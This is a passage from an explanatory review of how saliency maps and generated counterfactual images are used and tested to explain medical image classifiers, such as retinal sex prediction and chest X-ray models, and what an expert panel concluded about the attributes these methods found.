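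A BagNet does not compare patches with one another, so it could not have used the distance between the disc and the fovea, or the route a vessel takes across the retina. It performed well without this information, so at least some of the signs of sex must be visible in small areas. Men and women both have an optic disc and a macula, so something about how these look must differ. The map would be the same whether the difference was in colour, texture or the sharpness of an edge. Ilanchezian and colleagues accept that the exact nature of the evidence still needs research.

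### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look sensible without having much to do with the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and making new maps after each step. This progressively removes what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a lot.

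Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any training, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A map that neatly traces the vessels of a retina could therefore be showing the anatomy in the photograph rather than how the classifier works.

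A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which image. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the test images.

Doctors' opinions of a saliency map are a poor guide to whether it is right. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) mentions a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly.

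But Arun and colleagues got different results when they repeated the weight test on chest X-rays. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM both passed. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, failed, although it was the best of the eight methods they tried at locating disease. A likely reason, from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), is that the results of these tests depend on the task and the data. If so, a result from everyday photographs or chest X-rays does not settle whether a method works on fundus photographs. That matters because *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) used Guided Grad-CAM to suggest retinal signs of sex.

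A map can also stay the same when something important in the image changes. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts had trouble identifying the altered ones. The AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6%, but its saliency maps did not change.

### Comparing maps with doctors' outlines

The most direct test of a map's accuracy is to compare it with an expert's outline of the disease. Arun and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, where air collects around the lung. They scored each map on how well it highlighted all of the outlined area and nothing else, where 1 is perfect. The eight methods they tested scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.40.

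They also tried using the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images as the "map" for every patient. This average map scored 0.14, matching or beating most of the saliency methods, even though it used nothing from the patient's own X-ray. For pneumonia, it beat every method except XRAI.

More recent results are mixed. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately located the lesion's core. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests maps for chest X-rays more strictly. It compares each map with marked boxes and with radiologists' outlines, then covers the X-ray one patch at a time to see whether the highlighted patches matter. Every vision-language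 model (a system that answers questions about images in words) failed at least one of the three tests. Ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so saliency maps should not be dismissed altogether.

A poor score can be hard to interpret even with an outline to compare the map against. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested maps on 1,345 mammograms with cancer. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in 58% of the mammograms of less dense breasts and 44% of those of dense breasts. Adjusting for other differences between the cases removed about half of this gap. The main difference was that more of the cancers in dense breasts were calcifications.

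Jaheen then tested whether the classifiers were using the cancers at all. He filled in each cancer with a copy of the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the drop from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the classifier was using something else.

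### When nobody can draw the outline

Experts cannot outline a hidden feature, so there is no outline to compare with a saliency map. For example, ophthalmologists need the map because they cannot tell which part of a retina indicates that a patient is male.

New benchmarks have not solved this problem. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test set of expert-marked regions, limited to cases where editing the region changes the model's answer. Researchers could do the same editing for a feature that clinicians cannot see, but they would have no marked regions to start from.

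*Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (2026) measured how much of the highlighting fell inside the brain and whether it centred on a similar place in different people. The study did not limit its comparison to brain areas already linked with schizophrenia, because that would have biased it towards what was already known. This left little else to check. A map could do well on both measures and still highlight the wrong part of the brain.

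For pancreatic cancer, a saliency map from an earlier scan could be checked against the place where the tumour later appears, although a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the earliest changes might affect other parts of the gland. For a patient's sex, no later event will show which parts of the image contain the relevant features.

Researchers can still run three kinds of test without an outline. In one, called deletion, they remove the highlighted region and measure how much the prediction changes. A large change is evidence that the classifier depends on the region, if removing other regions of the same size has less effect.

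The result of this test can depend on what replaces the deleted region. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) deleted patches of breast MRI scans in order of importance, 5% at a time, and averaged the classifier's remaining confidence across the steps. Deleting the regions a good map ranks highest should make confidence fall quickly, so a lower score is better. When they replaced the patches with black, Grad-CAM scored almost the same as a random order, 0.347 against 0.355. When they instead made the network skip the patches in its calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Black squares are unlike anything the network has seen before, so they can disrupt its predictions wherever they are. The network was only moderately accurate, with 57% of its answers correct across three categories, but the same problem could affect any classifier,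 including one given a retinal image with a blank patch in place of the optic disc.

A drop in the score after deletion also does not show that the deleted region contains signs of the disease. In 94% to 99% of Jaheen's mammograms, removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted first, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM maps fell outside the cancer about half the time. A small drop does not prove that a region is uninformative either, because the classifier may find the same information elsewhere. For example, Gichoya and colleagues' networks could still predict race with the highlighted areas covered.

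Randomising the network's weights doesn't need an outline either. If the map changes, it depends on something the network has learned, though it can still highlight the wrong place. Failing the test is more informative, because a map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned cannot explain what it learned.

The remaining test is whether the maps stay similar when researchers retrain the same type of network from a different random starting point. Arun and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, using a scale on which 1 means identical maps and 0 means no similarity in structure. The average similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the saliency method. Networks trained to draw outlines scored 0.98.

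If saliency maps from retrained networks highlight the same location, it is probably not an accident of one training run. The location could still reflect a confounder, since all the networks learned from the same data. If the maps differ, the saliency method may be unreliable, or the networks may use different parts of the image. The second explanation is plausible when the same information is available in several places, as it seems to be for race in chest X-rays.

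The retinal studies provide a rough version of this test. Poplin and colleagues' attention maps and Ilanchezian and colleagues' BagNet both highlight the optic disc, although the studies used different networks and mapping methods. This agreement makes the disc a better lead than either study alone would. But both studies used photographs from UK Biobank. They also agree less about the rest of the retina, where one highlights the vessels and the other the macula.

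There is still no standard set of tests that a saliency map has to pass. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main challenges for explaining medical AI.

### What a location is good for

Sometimes a developer needs only a location to know what to investigate. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray with the label "D CLINO" in its top left corner. One attention head, a part of the network that decides how much weight to give each patch of the image, put 35% of its weight on that patch, 68 times what an even spread would have given it, and almost none on the lungs. The same head concentrated on the corners in 123 of 200 X-rays. Because a single head is a small part of a network, a deletion test would be needed to show that the label affected the predictions.

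Maps can also narrow the search for a hidden feature. Someone looking for differences between men's and women's retinas could measure an enormous number of things, most of which would show no difference. The optic disc takes up only a small part of a fundus photograph, so a map that highlights it leaves far fewer things to measure. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* takes this approach, using trained networks to suggest specific differences that researchers can then look for in the photographs. If a map is wrong, researchers waste some measurements, which is a much smaller risk than trusting it to explain a diagnosis.

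Selvaraju and colleagues hoped that people could eventually learn a task from the explanations of AI systems that are much better at it. A heat map was enough for the chest X-ray because anyone can read the letters in the corner. For the optic disc, ophthalmologists would also need to see how the disc differs between men and women.

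## How counterfactual images are generated

A counterfactual image is a copy of a photograph with only the changes that alter a classifier's prediction. If the classifier predicts sex from retinal photographs, an ophthalmologist can compare the same retina with and without those changes. Comparing a man's retina with a woman's would not show how the optic disc differs between the sexes, because any two people's retinas also differ in many ways unrelated to sex, such as the routes their vessels take.

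### The smallest realistic change

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, define a visual counterfactual as a minimal and realistic change that makes a classifier predict a chosen class with high confidence. Written as a search, the task is to start from an image x and find a new image x′ that

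minimises distance(x, x′), where p(target class | x′) is high and x′ looks like a real image

The distance can be the total difference between the two images' pixels, or it can be LPIPS, a score based on how differently a neural network represents the two images. LPIPS matches people's judgments of which images look alike better than pixel differences do.

A computer can easily calculate the distance and the classifier's probability, but no simple formula measures how real an image looks. A search that ignores realism usually finds an adversarial example, an image whose changes are too small to see but still fool the classifier.

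A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of the 262,144 brightness values in a 512 by 512 pixel photograph by a weight of either +0.00004 or −0.00004, then adds up the results to get the log-odds of "male". (Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%.) For one woman's photograph the total is −5, a probability of 0.7%. If we then make every pixel with a positive weight one shade brighter, out of 256 shades, and every pixel with a negative weight one shade darker, nobody could see the difference. But each change adds 0.00004, so together they add about 10.5 and raise the probability of "male" to 99.6%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02, so ordinary camera noise would not have this effect.

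For small changes to an image, a real network's gradients play the same role as the weights in a simple sum. *Explaining in Style* (2021) rejects adversarial examples as explanations because people usually cannot interpret the changes.

If the real signs of a patient's sex were faint and spread across the whole retina, the smallest change that added them to an image might be invisible. So when a search returns an invisible change, researchers can't tell from it whether they have found a quirk of the classifier or a real difference between men and women.

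A second network, an image generator, usually produces the counterfactual image. A generator trained on thousands of retinal photographs mostly produces images that look like retinas, so the search for a counterfactual is limited to changes that turn one plausible retina into another.

### How StylEx learns to draw

*Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, the generator that Lang and colleagues later used on medical images. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. StyleGAN2 is useful here because it generates each image from a long list of numbers, called the StyleSpace, and changing one number often changes a single visual property. The medical version has 5,952 of these numbers.

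StylEx starts from a real photograph, whereas an ordinary StyleGAN2 starts from random numbers and draws a retina that belongs to no real person. An encoder, a network that converts images into lists of numbers, processes the photograph, and the program appends the classifier's output for that photograph to the resulting list. The program then calculates the settings of all the controls from the list, and the generator uses them to redraw the photograph. The classifier is frozen, meaning it no longer learns.

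Training adjusts the encoder and the generator to reduce a total penalty, or loss:

loss = L(adversarial) + 0.1 × L(reconstruction) + 0.1 × L(classifier)

The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell that an image is generated. The reconstruction loss is the pixel difference between the original and the redrawn photograph plus their LPIPS distance, so it keeps the patient's retina recognisable. The classifier loss measures how much the classifier's output changes when it reads the redrawn photograph instead of the original:

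L(classifier) = the sum over classes of C(x) × ln[C(x) / C(x′)]

If the classifier gives the original image a 0.90 probability of "male" and the redrawn version 0.50, the loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the redrawn version gets 0.88, the loss is about 0.002. To keep the loss low, the generator has to reproduce the features the classifier relies on, even those that take up very little of the image.

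*Explaining in Style* tested whether involving the classifier in training the generator made a difference. The researchers counted how many of 1,000 images they could move to the other class by changing up to ten controls. For a classifier that detected diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, they could do this for every image with the full method. When they trained the generator without the classifier, they could not do it for any, because the generator drew only healthy-looking retinas. For a classifier that judged gender from faces, the figures were 83.2% with the classifier and 82.7% without it. An ordinary generator already draws beards and eyebrows, but it can leave out a small lesion with almost no penalty during training.

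However, the classifier loss does not require the details it preserves to be visible. In principle, the generator could satisfy the loss with a faint pattern that affects only the classifier, as in an adversarial example. *Explaining in Style* tested whether people could see consistent changes by showing them animations of one control and asking which of two further animations showed the same control. Participants chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time for faces, leaves, and cats and dogs, but the test did not include retinas.

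### Searching 5,952 controls

The trained generator has thousands of controls, most of which have little to do with the classifier's prediction. Lang and colleagues first discarded 2,048 controls that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes, which left 3,904. They then took 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and redrew each image twice for every remaining control, once with the control raised by four standard deviations of its normal variation between images and once with it lowered by the same amount. This meant drawing about 7.8 million images.

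For each control, the researchers recorded the percentage of images in each class whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. They kept a control if this percentage was above roughly 10% in both classes or 20% in one. They adjusted these cutoffs by hand for each classifier, aiming to keep about ten controls.

They also required that if raising a control made "male" more likely, lowering it had to make "female" more likely. A control that shifts the prediction the same way in both directions may just be degrading the image, and a classifier's predictions are unreliable on images unlike any it was trained on.

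Here is how the search might go for four controls, with invented numbers. One woman's photograph has a 0.30 probability of "male". Raising control A changes this to 0.62, a difference of 0.32, so the photograph counts towards control A's percentage. Control B changes it only to 0.36, so the photograph does not count towards control B's. After all 1,000 photographs, the results are:

| Control | Women's photographs changed | Men's photographs changed | Effect of raising it | Effect of lowering it | Result |
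|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 28% | More male | More female | Keep |
| B | 2% | 3% | More male | More female | Drop: too few changed |
| C | 41% | 37% | More male | More male | Drop: same effect both ways |
| D | 4% | 23% | More female | More male | Keep |

Controls A and D become attributes. For each one, the researchers make animations in which only that control changes, and people try to work out what they are seeing. In the real study, three to nine controls passed for each of the eight classifiers, including six for the sex classifier.

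These rules can discard real features. If unusually wide and unusually narrow vessels were both signs of a disease, a control for vessel width could push the prediction towards disease whichever way it was moved, and so fail the test. A classifier might also add up a hundred small cues, none of which changes the probability by 0.15 on its own. And the cutoff is harder to reach when the classifier is already confident, because moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.84 takes almost five times as large a shift in log-odds as moving it from 0.50 to 0.65. The original version of the search avoided the last problem by measuring changes before the conversion to probabilities. It could also combine several controls on one image, and in one example, three changes to a picture of a sick leaf each had a small effect but together reversed the prediction.

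To look for confounders, Lang and colleagues trained most of their classifiers to predict age and sex as well as the main label, then measured how each attribute affected the age and sex predictions. The eyeliner attribute, for instance, affected predictions of both low haemoglobin and female sex. This check can only detect confounders that the researchers thought to include, and a link to sex or age doesn't prove that an attribute is misleading.

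An attribute also can't be more informative than the classifier it comes from. Lang and colleagues aimed to use classifiers with AUCs of roughly 0.8 or more, and their classifier for sex reached 0.94. But the classifiers for smoking and high blood sugar reached only about 0.7, so the attributes derived from them explain predictions that are often wrong.

### Steering a diffusion model

More recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to draw by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. After t steps, the noisy image is

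xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × noise

where x₀ is the original image and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At the step where aₜ is 0.64, for example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise.

Ilanchezian and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1,000 steps on retinal photographs. To make a counterfactual, they add noise to a patient's photograph but stop halfway, so that much of the structure survives. The model then removes the noise. At every step of the removal, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class, and a distance penalty pulls it back towards the original.

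Their classifiers detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. When they used an ordinary classifier to add disease to healthy retinas, the lesions were hardly noticeable and the images often looked much like the originals. They therefore trained a second, "robust" classifier, which learned from adversarial examples to give the same answer when an image changed imperceptibly. Its gradients produced clearly visible lesions, but it was less accurate, getting 74% right when averaged over healthy and diseased photographs, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier.

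The researchers combined the robust and ordinary classifiers with a method called cone projection. At each step, they start from the robust classifier's gradient. If the angle between it and the ordinary classifier's gradient is too large, they turn the robust classifier's gradient until the angle is small enough.

Pairing an accurate classifier with a robustly trained one to generate counterfactual images works well for visible lesions but might not for hidden features. Robust training teaches a classifier to ignore tiny changes, and a hidden feature may consist of them. The images also depend on both classifiers, so they don't reflect only what the more accurate one uses.

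The method has no single correct "smallest change" to find, because the result also depends on the strength of the distance penalty. At a setting of 0.7, the changes were so small that 27% of attempts to make a diseased retina look healthy failed to change the prediction. At 0.3, only 6% failed. At 0.2, the lesions usually disappeared, but the vessels also changed heavily, although removing the lesions did not require it. The researchers chose 0.5, where 14% failed, partly by judging the images by eye.

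Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three. They succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With an older method without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists succeeded about 90% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether retinas had diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer. They correctly judged 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones, but this test used only generated images that had passed as real in the first test.

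Ophthalmologists can judge whether a generated lesion looks like diabetic retinopathy because they know what the disease looks like. They cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal image, so researchers could ask them whether a generated "male" retina looks real, but not whether it looks male.

The retinal method takes just over a minute per image. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up this kind of search by working on a compressed version of the image, and restricts the changes to the parts where the classifier's gradients are largest. It is up to 40 times faster than DiME, an earlier diffusion method, and changed the classifier's answer for 96.6% of images when converting between melanomas and harmless moles. But the team trained a new classifier on the compressed images, so the results don't explain an existing classifier that reads ordinary pixels.

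### DIFFusion and the average difference

Counterfactual images can be generated without a classifier to guide the changes. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) calculate the average difference between two groups of images and apply it to a single image.

They start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe an image's content, from a general-purpose network called CLIP. They average the embeddings of each class and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, Δc. They then add this direction to the embedding c of the image they want to change:

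new embedding = c + ω × Δc, where Δc = average of target class − average of original class

The number ω sets how far the embedding moves from one class toward the other. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and that the embeddings of retinas with drusen (deposits under the retina) averaged (0.6, 0.2) and those of normal retinas averaged (0.3, 0.4). The direction from drusen to normal would be (−0.3, 0.2). If a patient's scan with drusen had the embedding (0.7, 0.3), the new embedding would be (0.4, 0.5) with ω = 1 and (0.1, 0.7) with ω = 2, the value the researchers used for retinal scans.

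A diffusion model then draws an image to match the new embedding. The result could look like a different patient's retina. To prevent that, the researchers work backwards from the original scan to find the noise from which the model would reproduce it. They then generate the new image from the same noise, so that ideally the two images differ only because of the new embedding. They can also skip some of the early drawing steps to stay closer to the original.

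The researchers tried ten strengths for each image and kept the weakest one that changed the prediction of a group of three classifiers. They succeeded for 98% of cross-sectional retinal scans, compared with 50% for TIME, an earlier counterfactual method. For most of their datasets, about 50 images per class were enough to calculate a good direction, so the method is practical for rare diseases.

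The three classifiers only determine when the change stops. Its direction comes from the averages, so DIFFusion shows how the classes differ in the data rather than what any particular classifier uses. If the men in a dataset had darker retinas on average, DIFFusion could darken a retina to make it "male" even if the classifier did not use colour and relied entirely on the optic disc.

The difference between classes can also be a confounder. When Chiquier and colleagues converted photographs of squirreltail, a grass of dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones, the background changed more than the plant. But in photographs of dachshunds in jungles and corgis in deserts, the dogs changed most. The researchers treat this sensitivity to confounders as both a limitation and a way to reveal bias in a dataset.

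Whether a classifier uses the same differences matters a great deal for finding out how Poplin's network recognises a man's retina. It may not matter for teaching people to tell two classes apart, which is what Chiquier and colleagues tested.

### Starting from words, or from the classifier alone

StylEx finds controls first, and people name them afterwards. DiffEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), starts with the names. A model that handles both images and text lists properties that an image in a given field might have, from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". A diffusion model that follows written instructions adds each property to a set of sample images, and the program records the classifier's average score. DiffEx then explores specific versions of only the highest-scoring properties, so it doesn't have to test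 every combination.

DiffEx doesn't need a new generator for each classifier, and it names the attributes it finds. On a classifier of retinal disease, it found properties such as "macular hole", while StylEx mainly found general ones such as exudates, the fatty deposits left by leaking vessels. But DiffEx can only test properties that the first model lists and the second can generate. It could reveal that a classifier uses a familiar property that nobody had connected with the label, such as the colour of the optic disc, but not that it uses a texture that has no name.

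Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, create counterfactual images without a generator. They argue that a generator is itself a black box, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier or the generator's biases.

Their method begins with images that the classifier has labelled as diseased. A program covers different parts of each image to find a minimal set of pixels enough to produce the "diseased" label. To explain a "healthy" label on another image, it finds the most similar diseased image and looks up the brightness of the pixels that mattered there. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image and gradually shifts the brightness of the pixels inside it towards those values until the prediction changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

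Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that classifiers had labelled as negative. The better version of their method changed the prediction for 85% of the brain scans within a fairly strict limit on LPIPS distance, and for 67% of the skin images within a looser limit. The generators they compared it with often needed larger changes, and one GAN turned many patients' images into nearly the same picture.

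Kelly and colleagues don't require counterfactual images to look like disease, because they want the person checking a classifier to know if a meaningless grey patch is enough to make it predict a tumour. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, instead prefers a GAN because explanations based on the smallest change can look implausible. A patch can expose a weakness in a classifier, but a clinician who wants to learn a new sign needs to see something that could occur in a patient.

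The patch method also has drawbacks for hidden features. Covering parts of an image can disrupt a classifier for reasons unrelated to disease, as the deletion tests on saliency maps showed. By default, the method places the rectangle where the important pixels were in a different patient's image. A local change in brightness can't reproduce a signal spread through a whole organ. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

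### What can go wrong in the drawing

Counterfactual images can only show features that the generator is able to reproduce. Ilanchezian and colleagues tried to generate images of five levels of diabetic retinopathy, from none to most severe. The two most severe levels made up only about 1% of the photographs in their main training set, and the generated versions had a few scattered haemorrhages instead of the extensive bleeding real patients have. On cross-sectional scans, the model filled in the cavities left by disease but did not restore the retina's normal thickness.

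The researchers noticed these gaps because they knew what the images should have shown. If a generator left out a feature that clinicians can't see, nobody would see that it was missing. One warning sign would be that the classifier's prediction didn't change, and here its probability for the severe levels did stay low, in some cases below 0.25. But the prediction can change even when the image is incomplete. If a classifier uses both the optic disc and the macula to recognise a man's retina, changing the disc alone might be enough to change its prediction, and the macula would never appear in the explanation.

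Fine texture is especially easy to lose. Lang and colleagues' fundus classifier took images of 587 by 587 pixels, but their generator produced images of only 512 by 512. Zeng and colleagues compress each colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384 before changing it. They removed pacemakers from chest X-rays but did not try to add them, because diffusion models have difficulty producing such intricate objects. The texture that REDMOD measures in the pancreas would probably be much harder to preserve than a pacemaker, which is a large metal device that anyone can see on an X-ray.

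Researchers often have to exaggerate a subtle change before anyone can see it. In the StylEx search, a shift of four standard deviations would take an average photograph to a setting that only about one in 30,000 photographs would naturally reach, if the settings follow a bell curve. Lang and colleagues warn that large shifts can produce unrealistic images. Even when the image looks real, a clinician who learns to recognise the exaggerated sign may find the difference between actual patients too small to see.

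One control may also change several properties at once, a problem called entanglement. Ilanchezian and colleagues point out that the controls of GANs can mix features of the patient with camera type or lighting. Suppose a control makes the optic disc slightly larger and the whole retina slightly redder, and the prediction moves towards "male". An ophthalmologist would probably notice the colour, but the classifier might be responding only to the disc's size. To find out, researchers would have to change each property separately or measure both in real photographs.

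Even a clean, realistic change may be hard to interpret. Lang and colleagues found that experts could sometimes see an image changing in an animation but could not describe the change.

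## What experts made of the generated images

A person has to work out what changed in the images that StylEx generates. Lang and colleagues gave this job to a panel of nine: a radiologist, two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in how people use technology, and a scientist who had worked across several areas of medicine. Seven reviewed chest X-rays and eight reviewed eye photographs.

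In *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) explain why the panel included social scientists. Medical hypotheses often use the language of biology, which can make a social pattern look natural. Their extreme example is "drapetomania", a disease that 19th-century doctors made up to explain why enslaved people ran away.

### The panel's task

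The panel looked at classifiers for eight tasks. Doctors can already recognise a cataract or an abnormal chest X-ray, so those two tasks served as checks on the method. The label for high blood sugar was an HbA1c of 9% or more.

| Task | Image | AUC | Attributes found | Attributes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Front of the eye | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| High blood sugar | Front of the eye | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
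| Low haemoglobin | Front of the eye | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Sex | Retina | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Smoking | Retina | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| High systolic blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Abnormal X-ray | Chest | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Black or another race | Chest | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

The automatic search produced 42 attributes, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. According to Lang and colleagues' supplement, one expert in each field chose which ones. The expert considered whether the change was easy to see, whether it repeated another attribute and whether it seemed physiologically plausible.

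For each attribute, the panel saw five animated images and the change in the classifier's prediction. The clinicians first described the change in plain words, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and suggested a medical reason for it. The social scientists then read the clinicians' notes and looked for other explanations, such as the kind of patient who attends a particular clinic or the way staff use the camera. Everyone reviewed all the notes alone and searched the literature before the panel met. The members didn't have to agree, and they recorded the alternatives when more than one explanation was plausible.

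This procedure brings in many kinds of knowledge, but the nine opinions aren't all independent, because the later reviewers had already read what the clinicians thought they were seeing.

### Signs doctors already knew

According to the panel's notes, seven of the 15 attributes were signs that doctors already knew. The cataract classifier responded to pale spokes reaching from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and to a dimmer red reflection from the back of the eye. The classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged left side of the heart and a widened space between the lungs.

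The cataract result is a fairly easy test. The labels came from ophthalmologists' notes on the patients' photographs, so the classifier was learning to copy people who look for these signs. The blood pressure result is more impressive because its labels came from blood pressure measurements, which didn't direct the classifier to the arteries. StylEx still produced images in which the small arteries of the retina narrowed, a well-known effect of high blood pressure, as the predicted probability of the condition rose. It also showed wider retinal veins for smokers, and fainter vessels on the white of the eye for people with low haemoglobin.

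These results show that an expert can use generated images to identify a real sign that a classifier uses, but they show this only for signs the expert could already name.

### Confounders

The panel suspected that several other attributes came from the way the data had been collected. With the eyeliner attribute, for example, members built on one another's ideas. The engineers first described it as "eye makeup", and a clinician suggested that makeup was standing in for sex. The wider panel noticed that the change was specifically in black eyeliner, and asked whether the result would hold for people with darker skin or eyeliner of another colour. Bennett and colleagues suggest testing whether the link remains in a dataset of only women.

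The exposure of a chest X-ray also affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. The panel attributed this to very ill patients often having their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, which gives more variable exposure. Lang and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to their results and the panel's notes, the classifier rated darker, overexposed images as more abnormal, but according to their summary and discussion, it rated underexposed images that way. Portable machines can overexpose or underexpose an image, so the panel's explanation would fit both versions, which makes it harder to disprove.

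The panel also got the direction wrong for another attribute, the height of the collarbones in the image. X-rays of patients in bed are usually taken from the front, which makes the collarbones look higher. Black patients in the United States are hospitalized more often, so the panel expected high collarbones to make the classifier more likely to predict "Black", but they made it less likely. The researchers then checked their dataset, from a Boston hospital, and found that 69% of the X-rays of Black patients were taken from the front, compared with 76% for white patients. The attribute's effect therefore matched the dataset, though not the general pattern the panel had in mind.

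The doctors first saw images showing changes in corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, without knowing whether a thicker ring raised or lowered the prediction. They expected it to mean higher blood sugar, because the ring is more common in older people, who they thought probably have worse control of their diabetes. The classifier had instead learned to associate a thicker ring with lower blood sugar. Researchers who knew the dataset pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that sends its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain in it tend to be healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age from the dataset supported this explanation.

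The doctors' first explanation was sensible but wrong. If the prediction had happened to change as they expected, the panel might well have accepted this explanation without looking for another.

The panel was especially careful in interpreting the findings about race. More conspicuous bones, which can be a sign of higher bone density, made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel declined to conclude that the difference is biological, because nutrition, environment and other factors missing from the dataset could also explain it.

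### Two possible new signs

Two of the 15 attributes looked like possible discoveries. The panel linked one of them, a pale eyelid margin associated with high blood sugar, to disease of the eyelid's oil glands (meibomian glands).

Some evidence supports this link. *Meibomian Gland Dysfunction and Dropout in Diabetic Patients with Non-Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy*, published in 2024, found that people with diabetic eye disease had lost more of these glands than people without diabetes. But everyone in Lang and colleagues' eye dataset had diabetes, and their classifier separated patients with very high blood sugar from patients with better control, so that comparison doesn't directly explain what the classifier learned. *Meibomian Glands and Tear Film Findings in Type 2 Diabetic Patients* is more relevant because it suggests that worsening gland disease may partly reflect poor blood sugar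 control. However, the study was small, and it found impaired glands even in patients whose HbA1c was good.

Both studies are about the glands rather than the colour of the eyelid. The panel also listed other possible causes of a paler eyelid margin, including medicines, irritants, make-up and hygiene habits. Lang and colleagues say doctors should not use a pale margin on its own to screen for high blood sugar.

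The other candidate was in the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The more visible these vessels were in a photograph, the more likely the classifier was to predict "male". Lang and colleagues note that earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel wondered whether the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or in the pigmentation of the retina, either of which might explain the link.

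Research on the choroid doesn't settle whether its vessels should be easier to see in men or in women. The vessels tend to show through more when the choroid is thin, according to *The Characteristics of Peripapillary Retinal Perfusion by Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography*, so if men had thicker choroids, their vessels should be harder to see. *Choroidal and Retinal Thicknesses in Healthy Eyes* cites one study that found thicker choroids in men and two that found no difference. Its own scans covered an unusually wide area and showed thicker choroids in women, mainly towards the edge of the retina.

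The visibility of the vessels may also depend on age. *The prevalence and 6-year incidence of myopic tessellation* examined photographs of 6,453 adults in rural China for tessellation, a pattern in which the large choroidal vessels show through. It was present in 9.2% of men and 10.5% of women, a difference that could be due to chance. Before age 50 it was more common in men, and after 50 it was more common in women. The mix of ages in a dataset could therefore affect which sex seems to have the more visible vessels. The UK Biobank volunteers in Lang and colleagues' dataset joined between the ages of 40 and 69, a range that includes ages on both sides of 50.

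The description of this attribute is not fully settled. In its notes, the panel described vessels becoming more visible in men. In their discussion, Lang and colleagues instead mention an attribute in which more pigmentation made "female" more likely. These could be the same change, because pigment hides the choroid. But a researcher working from the first description would measure vessels, while one working from the second would measure colour.

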